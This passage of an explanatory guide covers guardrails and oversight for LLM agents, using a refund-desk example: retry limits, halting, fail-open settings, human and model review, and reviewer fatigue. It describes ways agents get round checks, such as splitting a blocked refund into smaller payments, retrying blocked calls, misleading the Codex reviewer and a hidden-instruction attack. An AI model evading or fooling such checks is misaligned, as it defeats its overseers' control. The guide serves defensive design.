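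Rules that consider earlier calls can block some of these workarounds. If the shop's check rejects a $700 refund on a $70 order, the agent might propose ten payments of $70. A check that adds up all payments on the order would stop the second one. Sankar and colleagues' system also won't repeat a single-use action while the result of the first attempt is unknown, so a payment that times out can't go through twice.

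Checks on tool calls can't stop harm that the agent does in its reply. With Sankar and colleagues' system in place, attacks that work through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs, down from 41.0%. A check might stop the refund agent from sending a customer's address through a tool, but the agent could still include the address in its reply, so the reply needs its own check.

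Agents can also keep proposing the same call after it is blocked. In Sankar and colleagues' test, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when it was given no explanation, and 144 for 104 when it was given the rule and the hint. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) recorded a longer loop, in which an agent retried a broken tool 12 times in a row during a run that used almost 48,000 tokens. No check had rejected that agent's call, but an agent that mistakes a rejection for a temporary fault could behave in the same way.

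In Sun and colleagues' tests, Tri-Guard returned "update" 1,885 times. One further revision led to "proceed" or "refuse" in 93.4% of these cases, and only 2.5% reached the revision limit, so a low limit should affect few cases.

| System | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| TRIAD | 3 checks per step | The run ends without the tool call |
| Naik and colleagues' checks | 2 retries | The system blocks the call and alerts a person |
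| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's guardrail | 2 retries per step | The run ends and counts as a failure |
| Claude Code | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | The user decides, or the process ends if there is no user |

A limit on each step doesn't cap the total number of rejections in a run. An agent could propose a forbidden payment, switch to a harmless lookup after the rejection, and propose the payment again at the next step. Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals per session covers this pattern. The refund desk could set a lower limit, because a normal refund takes only a few calls.

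## Blocking an output and halting a run

When an agent runs out of attempts, or a failure is too serious to retry, the system has to withhold the output, end the run, or take the whole agent out of service.

| | What the user sees | What remains | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding one output | A stock message, an error or an empty reply | The run, with all its earlier steps | Nobody has to, because the agent can continue |
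| Ending one run | An error, or whatever message the application shows | The effects of completed steps, without the rest of the job | The user or the application |
| Taking the agent out of service | A notice, or a person instead of the agent | Any runs in progress, each at a different stage | An administrator or the vendor |

Applications can easily mishandle a withheld output. Microsoft filters the answers of models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. If an answer fails the filter, the request still counts as successful, but the answer is empty and a field lists the content filter as the reason the text ended. Long answers occasionally come back cut short instead. An application that checks only for errors would show the customer a blank or incomplete reply.

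LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and model providers, lets developers choose what happens when an output fails a check. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, "block" returns an error, while "passthrough" replaces the answer with a message about the violation and reports no error. Passthrough suits a chat window, but a program that expects a refund record would receive the violation message instead.

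OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews actions beyond the limits set for Codex, the company's coding agent. If the reviewer denies three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex shows a warning and stops working on the request without closing the conversation. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

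Turning a feature off may not stop runs that are already using it. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's automatic mode for an organisation, and Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers. New sessions then start in manual mode, where the user approves most actions. Before version 2.1.251, sessions already running in automatic mode stayed in it until they ended, even if an administrator disabled it. If a switch at the refund desk worked that way, it would stop new runs, but agents in the middle of a job could still pay customers. Revoking the agents' access to the payment tool would stop those payments too.

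### Exceptions and tripwires

Most libraries halt a run by raising an exception, which stops the current function and passes control to the nearest code written to handle that kind of error.

OpenAI's Guardrails library has a version called a tripwire. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation raises an exception with details such as the check's name and the stage at which it ran. The application can use these to choose a message for the user. A developer can also suppress the exception and read the results instead, but then the violation has no effect unless the application acts on it.

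Tool calls work differently in that library's version for agents. By default, a violation blocks the call but the agent continues, so it can explain the problem to the user. Turning on "block_on_tool_violations" makes a violation halt the run, although the name suggests it only controls blocking.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an input or output check returns true or false. If it returns true, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. Input and output checks raise different errors, so an application can decline a forbidden request and apologise for a faulty answer.

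OpenAI illustrates this with a check that uses a second model to detect maths homework. The sample code has the condition backwards, so it halts every request that isn't homework and allows those that are. A newer OpenAI guide has the correct condition. In both versions, if the second model returned no answer, the condition would be false and the run would continue.

Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* warns against raising an exception directly inside an SDK tool check, because the exception may halt the run or the SDK's default tool-error handler may suppress it. A developer who wants to halt the run should return the SDK's own "throw exception" result instead.

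### Why a halt can come too late

By default, the SDK runs its check on the customer's message alongside the agent. If the check takes two seconds and the agent calls the payment tool after one and a half, a failed check halts the run half a second after the payment.

A model call may continue even after a check fails. With the Gray Swan check, LiteLLM withholds the answer but leaves the model running, so the operator still pays for the answer. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* instead describes a gateway that cancels the model request as soon as a parallel input check fails.

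The developer adeelmc reported a worse case in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*. The SDK raised the exception correctly, but OpenAI's traces showed tools still running afterwards. The report concerns version 0.1.0, an early release, so later versions may behave differently. A team can test its own version with a slow check and a harmless tool that records when it runs.

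Checks can also be attached to the wrong part of a workflow. The SDK runs input checks only for the first agent and output checks only for the last. Suppose the shop uses one agent to read the customer's message, another to make the refund and a third to write the reply. An input or output check attached to the refund agent would never run. A check on the reply would run after the payment, so only a check on the payment tool could block the refund before it was paid.

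### A half-finished refund

Suppose the refund agent pays the customer and then saves the refund record, because the record has to include the payment's reference number. A slow check detects a problem between the two steps and halts the run. The customer has the money, but the shop's database shows no refund. If someone starts the job again, the agent finds no refund recorded for the order and pays a second time. A check that adds up earlier refunds from the shop's database would also miss the first payment.

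A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state from which the run can resume. In LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents, a resumed run skips completed steps but restarts any step that was in progress. If one step both pays a customer and records the payment, resuming the run could pay the customer twice. Using separate steps reduces this risk, but the run can still stop after the payment and before the next checkpoint.

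To close this gap, the shop has to make the refund idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. It can attach a unique key to each refund, if its payment provider ignores a second request with the same key. The key should come from the customer's request rather than the amount the model writes, because a restarted model may write a different amount. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* avoids some of this variation by saving the results of completed model calls and reusing them after a restart.

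AWS lists using checkpoints without idempotent steps (steps that are safe to repeat) as a common mistake. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's record of what it has done but doesn't reverse a bank transfer it has already made, so the agent can pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment, among other failures.

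Undoing the transfer takes a separate, compensating action. Database researchers developed this approach in the 1980s and called it a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating operations, normally in reverse order.

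For a refund, the steps might be to mark the order as refunded, pay the customer and send a confirmation. The compensating actions would be to send a correction, recover the money and remove the mark, but only removing the mark is fully under the shop's control. Compensation is also rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

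The system also needs a way to choose the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find both the action and its inputs, since the model could get either wrong. *POLAR* (2026) instead works out the recovery steps from a formal description of the tools before the original action runs. Before approving a payment, a reviewer can then see how the system would undo it.

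If a run halts after paying a refund but before recording it, whether to reverse the payment depends on the customer's claim. If the claim was valid, the shop should let the refund stand and add the missing record. If it was false, the shop should try to recover the money. A halt therefore needs a safe final state, in which the refund is complete, fully reversed, or locked until someone resolves it.

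The lock matters most when nobody knows whether the payment went through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error from a web service doesn't prove the action failed, because the service may have paid the customer before the connection dropped. Like Sankar and colleagues' system, *Agent libOS* (2026) won't automatically repeat an action until there is enough evidence of what happened the first time.

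The shop could do the same by saving a "payment started" entry, with the unique key, before it calls the payment tool. After a halt, a program would check with the provider whether a payment with that key exists. If so, it would complete the record or send a doubtful claim to staff. If the provider confirmed that no payment existed or was pending, the program could close the entry or allow a new attempt. If the provider gave no clear answer, the order would stay locked.

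### When the check gives no verdict

When a check crashes or times out, a fail-open setting lets the output through, and a fail-closed setting withholds it. TrueFoundry offers three settings, each of which combines this choice with a response to outputs that fail the check.

| Setting | After a fail verdict | When the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce but ignore on error | Block | Let through |
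| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

Other products have different defaults, and LiteLLM's defaults vary between checks. The Gray Swan check fails open, while checks that use the interface described in LiteLLM's *\[BETA\] Generic Guardrail API* fail closed. The Palo Alto Networks check in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* also fails closed. Mend's *Error handling* describes a library that fails open but marks the result to show that the check didn't run.

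| Product | Default when there is no verdict |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Let through |
| Mend's library | Let through, with a flag |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | Let through, with an error marker |
| LiteLLM, Gray Swan check | Let through and log |
| LiteLLM, generic interface | Block |
| LiteLLM, Palo Alto Networks check | Block |
| Claude Code's automatic mode, server review | Deny the action |

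The names of these settings can be misleading. OpenAI and Mend both call their fail-open setting "fail-safe", and TrueFoundry describes "enforce but ignore on error" as the safest default. By "safe" they mean that the application keeps working, but for a payment it is usually safer to withhold the money.

A single product can also have separate settings for different failures. Fiddler sells checks that work with LiteLLM. By default, its sample configuration blocks the request if the Fiddler service is unreachable, but lets it through if the service is reachable and a detector inside it fails. A team that tested its setup only by disconnecting the service would wrongly conclude that every failure blocks the request.

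A system can run the check again before it falls back on either setting. LiteLLM's generic interface can resend a check up to five times after a timeout or a lost connection. If 1% of the shop's checks timed out at random, one retry would reduce the number that end without a result from 100 a day to about 1. Retries wouldn't help if the service were down for an hour.

The retry should apply only to errors. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* suggests handling temporary errors by listing the same check twice, so that an output that fails the first time gets a second try. But this also retries real fail verdicts, which gives bad refunds another chance to pass, as a re-ask does. If the refund check's mistakes on the two tries were independent, its miss rate would rise from 10% to 19%.

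### What an outage lets through

An outage of about two hours is realistic. In November 2025, a faulty update broke the bot-detection system at Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites, and its network failed to deliver much of that traffic for about two hours and ten minutes.

If the refund desk's 10,000 refunds are spread evenly over the day, about 903 arrive in that time. At the assumed 2% violation rate, 18 of them are bad and 885 are good.

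| Setting | Bad refunds paid during the outage | Good refunds withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | 0 | 885 |
| Enforce but ignore on error | 18 | 0 |
| Audit | 18 | 0 |

A working check would have let through about 2 bad refunds and blocked about 9 good ones. If the check fails open, the shop therefore pays 16 extra bad refunds because of the outage. Under audit, the outage doesn't change payments, because the shop pays all 18 bad refunds anyway.

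Bad refunds accumulate at about 8 an hour. A ten-minute outage would let through one or two, but a wrong setting can last much longer. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of an error that stops a check from running. If that error made the check fail open for two weeks, the shop would pay 2,800 bad refunds. LiteLLM's Palo Alto Networks check reduces this risk by always blocking after a configuration error, even if the developer has chosen to let requests through during outages.

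These figures also hold only if outages are unrelated to the refunds. An attacker who found a message that made the check time out could send it with every false claim, and a fail-open setting would let them all through.

Failing closed withholds 49 good refunds for every bad one, however long the outage lasts. This does less harm if the shop queues the refunds and checks them once the service recovers, because most customers would then get their money a few hours late. A customer in a live chat can't wait that long for a reply, so a check on the tone of replies might reasonably fail open.

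Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the company should have let traffic through when its bot detector failed. Cloudflare has since finished the work that it says would have prevented the outage. Letting traffic through makes sense for a website, where an undetected bot usually does little harm, but not for payments. The outage also disabled a check on Cloudflare's own login page, which locked out some customers when they most needed to change their settings. The shop should make sure staff can restart the refund agent without passing through the check that failed.

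### Halting by default

A halt is easy to reason about because a run that has properly stopped takes no further actions, so an investigator only has to work out what it had already done. Halting also reveals errors in the check early. A developer would quickly notice the reversed condition in OpenAI's homework check, because ordinary requests would fail. In log-only mode, the same mistake could go unnoticed for weeks.

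Exceptions also let an application handle different failures in different ways, which is why Guardrails AI recommends them for complex applications. The shop's code could catch an exception about a badly formatted date and repair the date, but end the run if the payment account was wrong. An application can therefore use exceptions to signal failures without halting on every one. But if the developer forgets to handle a new kind of failure, the run stops instead of continuing with a bad output.

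The main argument against halting by default is lost work. Suppose every tool call has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, as Anthropic measured for Claude Code, and each false alarm forces the agent to start again. To complete *n* calls in a row, with a chance *q* = 0.996 that each one avoids a false alarm, the agent needs on average

(1/*q*^*n* − 1) / (1 − *q*)

calls. A job of 100 calls would take about 123, and a job of 500 would take about 1,600. If the agent could instead resume from a checkpoint after each call, the longer job would take only about 502. The formula assumes that false alarms are independent. If a fixed rule wrongly rejects a call that the job requires, the agent will never finish, with or without checkpoints.

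Halting a run also prevents an agent from completing tasks it could have done another way. OpenAI reports that when the reviewer denies an action in Codex, the agent then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

Frequent halts also put pressure on a team to remove the check. At the assumed rates, the refund check would end 98 valid refund runs a day, and the staff who dealt with those customers could reasonably complain. When too many routine actions in Codex need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the agent's permissions so that those actions no longer need it, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. The shop could likewise exempt order lookups from review and keep the check on payments.

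## Passing the decision to a person or another model

Blocking every refund that raises an alarm would stop all 278 that the refund desk's check flags each day, including 98 good ones. Escalation sends each alarm to a reviewer, who can release the good refunds and stop the rest. How well this works depends on how many requests the reviewer gets and what information each one includes.

### From the alarm to the decision

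The OpenAI Agents SDK handles every tool call that needs approval in the same way. For the refund agent, the steps would be as follows:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the SDK records an interruption instead of running the payment tool.
2. The run pauses and returns the pending request with its saved state.
3. The application shows a reviewer the payment and the reason for the alarm.
4. The reviewer approves or rejects the payment.
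5. The application resumes the same run. After an approval, the payment goes out. After a rejection, the agent can change course, or the application can end the run.

The developer has to write the third and fourth steps. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of each pending tool and then approves it without asking anyone, so a team that copied the code unchanged would approve every pending tool automatically.

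The shop also has to decide in advance who answers, by when, and what happens if nobody does. The reviewer needs the authority to refuse. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) also lists a short summary of the action, a target and authorisation that the reviewer can verify, any warning signs, and enough time. The deadline depends on how long a customer can reasonably wait, perhaps four hours for a refund. OpenAI recommends blocking sensitive cybersecurity actions if the review times out, and the same rule suits payments. The shop could withhold the money, tell the customer about the delay and pass the case to a second reviewer.

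An approval should cover only the amount and account that the reviewer saw. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend checking again if the details change after the review. The program should also look up the order again before it pays, in case a colleague has refunded the customer by phone during the pause.

A reviewer's rejection can be ambiguous. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They recommend distinguishing the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. If a reviewer rejects a $70 refund because the customer has no claim, an agent told only that the refund was rejected may propose $60 instead.

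### Fourteen hours of review a day

Handling 278 alarms at three minutes each takes 834 minutes, or about 14 hours. Two people working eight-hour days could handle 320 alarms, but one person could handle 160 and would leave 118 unanswered. If the shop paid unanswered refunds after the deadline, about 76 bad refunds would go out each day. If it withheld them, about 42 customers with valid claims would join the backlog each day.

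Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 10,000 refunds a day, the first would need 960 more daily reviews, or 48 hours of work at three minutes each.

Tired reviewers may also make more mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no errors up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through.

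If each refund reviewer had a capacity of 50 alarms under the same model, one person reading all 278 would catch about 72 of the 180 bad refunds, and two splitting them would catch about 108. Six would catch them all, because none would read more than 50. Turan assumed this curve rather than measuring it, and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the figures only illustrate how workload could matter. The simulation also suggests that a fraudster could file dozens of harmless but odd-looking claims to tire the reviewer before filing a false one.

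### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic mode would become the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. To compare the mode with approval by users, it had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

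Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request never ran anything dangerous. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier behind automatic mode blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
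| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone stopped. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so they would have been a weak second check.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who click quickly may also get through more requests.

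The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Clearly dangerous commands may also be easier for a classifier to catch than real cases, of which Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and wants agents to run for longer without interruption. The experiment is good evidence that people who approve dozens of routine commands can miss an obvious danger, but much weaker evidence that a trained employee who reads a few flagged refunds would do the same.

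Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Users evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because they see a danger. Most commands are safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's third comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions, and the accounts involved had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4%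 in automatic mode.

This gap is harder to interpret than the experiment's result, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ even if the modes were equally safe.

### Why reviewers miss bad actions

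People did better in a study where bad requests were more common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who ruled on every action blocked about 60% of these oversteps. The oversteps were milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

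The difference fits a known problem in airport security. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They look at fewer objects in each image and more readily conclude that it contains no target.

Of the refunds that fail the shop's check, 65% are bad, compared with about 2% of all its refunds. This favours sending reviewers only the outputs that fail a check. A better model would shrink this advantage, because most alarms would then be false and staff could get used to approving the flagged refunds.

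Reviewers' habits can also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In the same projects over the same months, the approval rate for code written by people fell. The study did not measure code quality directly, so improvements in the agents' code may explain some of the extra approvals.

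People who are careful in one kind of review aren't always careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. A developer can catch a mistake in code later, but a command may delete a file before the developer notices anything wrong.

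### How Claude Code and Codex use a second model

Claude Code's automatic mode passes a decision to a person only after other options have failed. Tools that can't change anything run without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut false alarms to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous ones, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

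Claude usually looks for another route after a block, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false alarms were independent, the chance of blocking three given harmless calls in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and it would take about 5,000 harmless calls to produce twenty false alarms. So a run that reaches either limit probably has a real problem or needs an action that the classifier keeps wrongly refusing, and a person can find out which. Requests for manual approval at this point are rare and follow a series of refusals, so users may read them more carefully than the routine requests in the tester experiment.

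OpenAI's reviewer for Codex similarly takes over approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. According to OpenAI, this change of reviewer gives the agent no new permissions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's existing limits and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3, so users answered 3 requests instead of 720.

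The reviewer also makes mistakes that users don't see. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions succeeded against Codex 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when the reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

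At the refund desk, a second model could read the 278 alarms before the staff do. If it correctly releases 90% of the good refunds and wrongly releases 10% of the bad ones, it would release 88 good refunds and 18 bad ones, and leave 172 for people to read. That saves 5.3 hours of review a day, or about 18 minutes for each extra bad refund. Most bad refunds probably cost the shop more than 18 minutes of an employee's wages, so the shop should let the second model release only small refunds, or use it to sort the queue.

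### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

A check that only passes or fails an action can't distinguish a harmful request from an unclear one. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to choose between three decisions for each tool call:

- **execute**, for contained actions such as searches and small edits;
- **ask**, for actions that may be acceptable but lack a detail or clear authority, or that would have a large, irreversible effect;
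- **refuse**, for actions such as leaking internal data or destroying audit records.

A payment with no amount would prompt a question, as would a large payment that the user had already authorised.

Chen and colleagues created the training data by having agents carry out tasks on working copies of office software, such as a ticketing system and a medical records system. They added examples from five public benchmarks, for a total of 9,203 actions. Two language models labelled each action using a list of 14 patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements and reviewed the whole test set. Some examples included a note about the user's preferences, so the same edit could need approval from a cautious user but not from a permissive one.

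A developer can adjust how often the model asks without retraining it. If "refuse" is the most likely decision, the model refuses. Otherwise, it calculates

*q* = P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)]

and executes the action only if *q* reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for execute, 30% for ask and 10% for refuse. Then *q* is 0.67, so the model asks at a threshold of 0.68 and executes at 0.5. The threshold never overrides a refusal.

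At 0.68, Safety Sentry made the right decision for 91.0% of test actions, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other models. It asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Safety Sentry was trained on examples labelled by the same rules as the test, and the other models weren't, which partly explains the gap.

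On an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training data, accuracy fell to 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5%. Each review added 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent took for its own step.

These rates would overwhelm the refund desk if Safety Sentry reviewed every payment. Unnecessary questions on 5.05% of the 9,800 good refunds each day would create about 495 requests, or 25 hours of work. At the rate for the unfamiliar email service, the work would take about 81 hours. The shop would need to lower the threshold, train the model on its own refunds, or use it only for payments that fail the existing check.

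### Asking fewer and better questions

Sending people fewer requests saves time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will judge the remaining ones well. In Yan's study, one group saw only the 10 actions that a model had escalated, including all 7 that went too far. This group approved those 7 actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that ruled on all 18 actions.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Requests fell to an average of 10.9, but participants approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The study doesn't establish why. The shop can avoid some of this by deciding clear cases in advance, for example with a rule that refunds never go to an account unrelated to the order.

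The content of a request can matter more than the number of requests. A request that shows only a command may not show what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Uninformative requests like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in its analysis.

Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

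The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer ruled on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
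| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen put the user's restriction at the top and included one statement explaining that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

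For a refund, the reviewer's screen could show the order total, the returned items, any earlier refunds and the source of the account number. A sentence such as "This payment would bring refunds on a $70 order to $140" would save the reviewer from adding up the refunds.

A person can also approve a whole plan instead of several small requests. The refund agent might propose to confirm the return, pay $70 to the original card and email the customer. One approval could cover all three steps, provided a program compares each later call with the plan and requests approval again if the amount or account changes. Anthropic's rejection rates suggest that people engage with plans, but don't show that people catch more dangers in them.

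Long jobs may need further checkpoints, because an agent can go wrong after the user has approved its plan. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming at intermediate points with confirming once at the end. According to Salerno and colleagues, its 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points.

### Planted test cases

A shop can't judge its reviewers by their approval rates. A reviewer who approves 35% of the alarms may be releasing the 98 good refunds or choosing at random. Reviewers' confidence is no better a guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran only generic checks.

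*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known bad outputs into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long used this method. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe systems that add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then see weapons more often and get regular feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of the added pictures to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

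At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats added to images. But screeners who rated a sample of these images found 34% unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If people learn to recognise the fakes, a high catch rate may be weak evidence that they catch real threats.

The refund desk could plant ten bad refunds a day, which would add half an hour of review. After 20 working days, it would have 200 results, so a measured catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. It should also plant good refunds, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every bad one. Old cases with new names and order numbers would look more realistic than invented ones, but someone has to work out the right answer for each without time pressure. The payment tool must refuse every planted case,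 even if the reviewer approves it.

The shop can also use the results to replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a measured one. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted cases in their first 60 alarms but only 60% after that, the shop should limit each person to 60 alarms a day. It would then need five reviewers to cover 278 alarms, even though the total is only 14 hours of work.

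## Matching the response to the severity of the violation

Reviewers have limited time, so the shop has to decide in advance which failures to log, correct, block or escalate. Five properties of a failure settle most of this:

- how much harm the output would do if the system delivered it;
- whether anyone could undo that harm;
- how likely the alarm is to be true;
- whether only one correction is plausible;
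- how long the user can wait.

The size of the harm and the chance of undoing it combine into a single average loss. Suppose the agent refunds $700 on a $70 order, which is $630 too much. If the shop recovers such overpayments 60% of the time, and each attempt costs $15 in staff time, the average loss is 0.4 × 630 + 15 = $267. Nobody can recall a card number that has gone to the wrong customer, so the full loss counts.

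The last two properties rule some responses out. A program can't safely repair an output that has several plausible corrections, and a customer in a live chat can't wait four hours for a reviewer.

### Why severity and confidence need separate numbers

Severity is how bad a violation would be, and confidence is how likely the alarm is to be true. Multiplying them gives the expected loss from delivering the output, but the right response also depends on the expected cost of blocking a good one. Suppose a shop gets two alarms. The first has a 95% chance of being true and the violation would cost $20, while the second has a 3.8% chance and the violation would cost $500. Both have an expected loss of $19. If wrongly blocking a good output costs $40, blocking costs an average of $2 for the first alarm and about $38 for the second. The shop should therefore block the first output, but delivering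 the second is better than blocking it.

Commercial content filters measure different things under similar names. Google's *Safety settings* describes filters in the Gemini API that block content based on its probability of being unsafe, not on its severity. In its example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe.

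| Filter | What its levels measure | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Probability | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| Google Cloud, through the API | Probability and severity | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later |
| Google Cloud, through the console | Probability | Off |
| Microsoft, Azure | Severity | Medium threshold for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm |
| AWS, Amazon Bedrock | Confidence | The developer sets a strength for each filter |

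According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the Google Cloud API by default blocks a text if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen threshold. At the "only high" setting, it would therefore block a text that is probably harmless but has a high severity score, and also a near-certain violation of negligible severity.

Microsoft defines its severity levels by the content of the text. For example, a message asking for advice from someone struggling after a friend's death counts as low-severity self-harm content. The default medium threshold lets it through, which is sensible because blocking it could do more harm than delivering it. Some of Microsoft's other checks, such as the one for copyrighted text, have no severity levels.

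The word "high" can also mean opposite things. In Google's filters, blocking only "high" scores is the most lenient setting apart from turning the filter off. In Bedrock, "high" is the strictest setting and blocks even low-confidence matches. A team that copied its settings from one product to the other by name would reverse their strictness.

These levels don't account for the cost to a particular business. A filter may rate a reply that promises the wrong refund as safe because the reply contains no violence or hate.

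### From Chow's rule to a cost for each response

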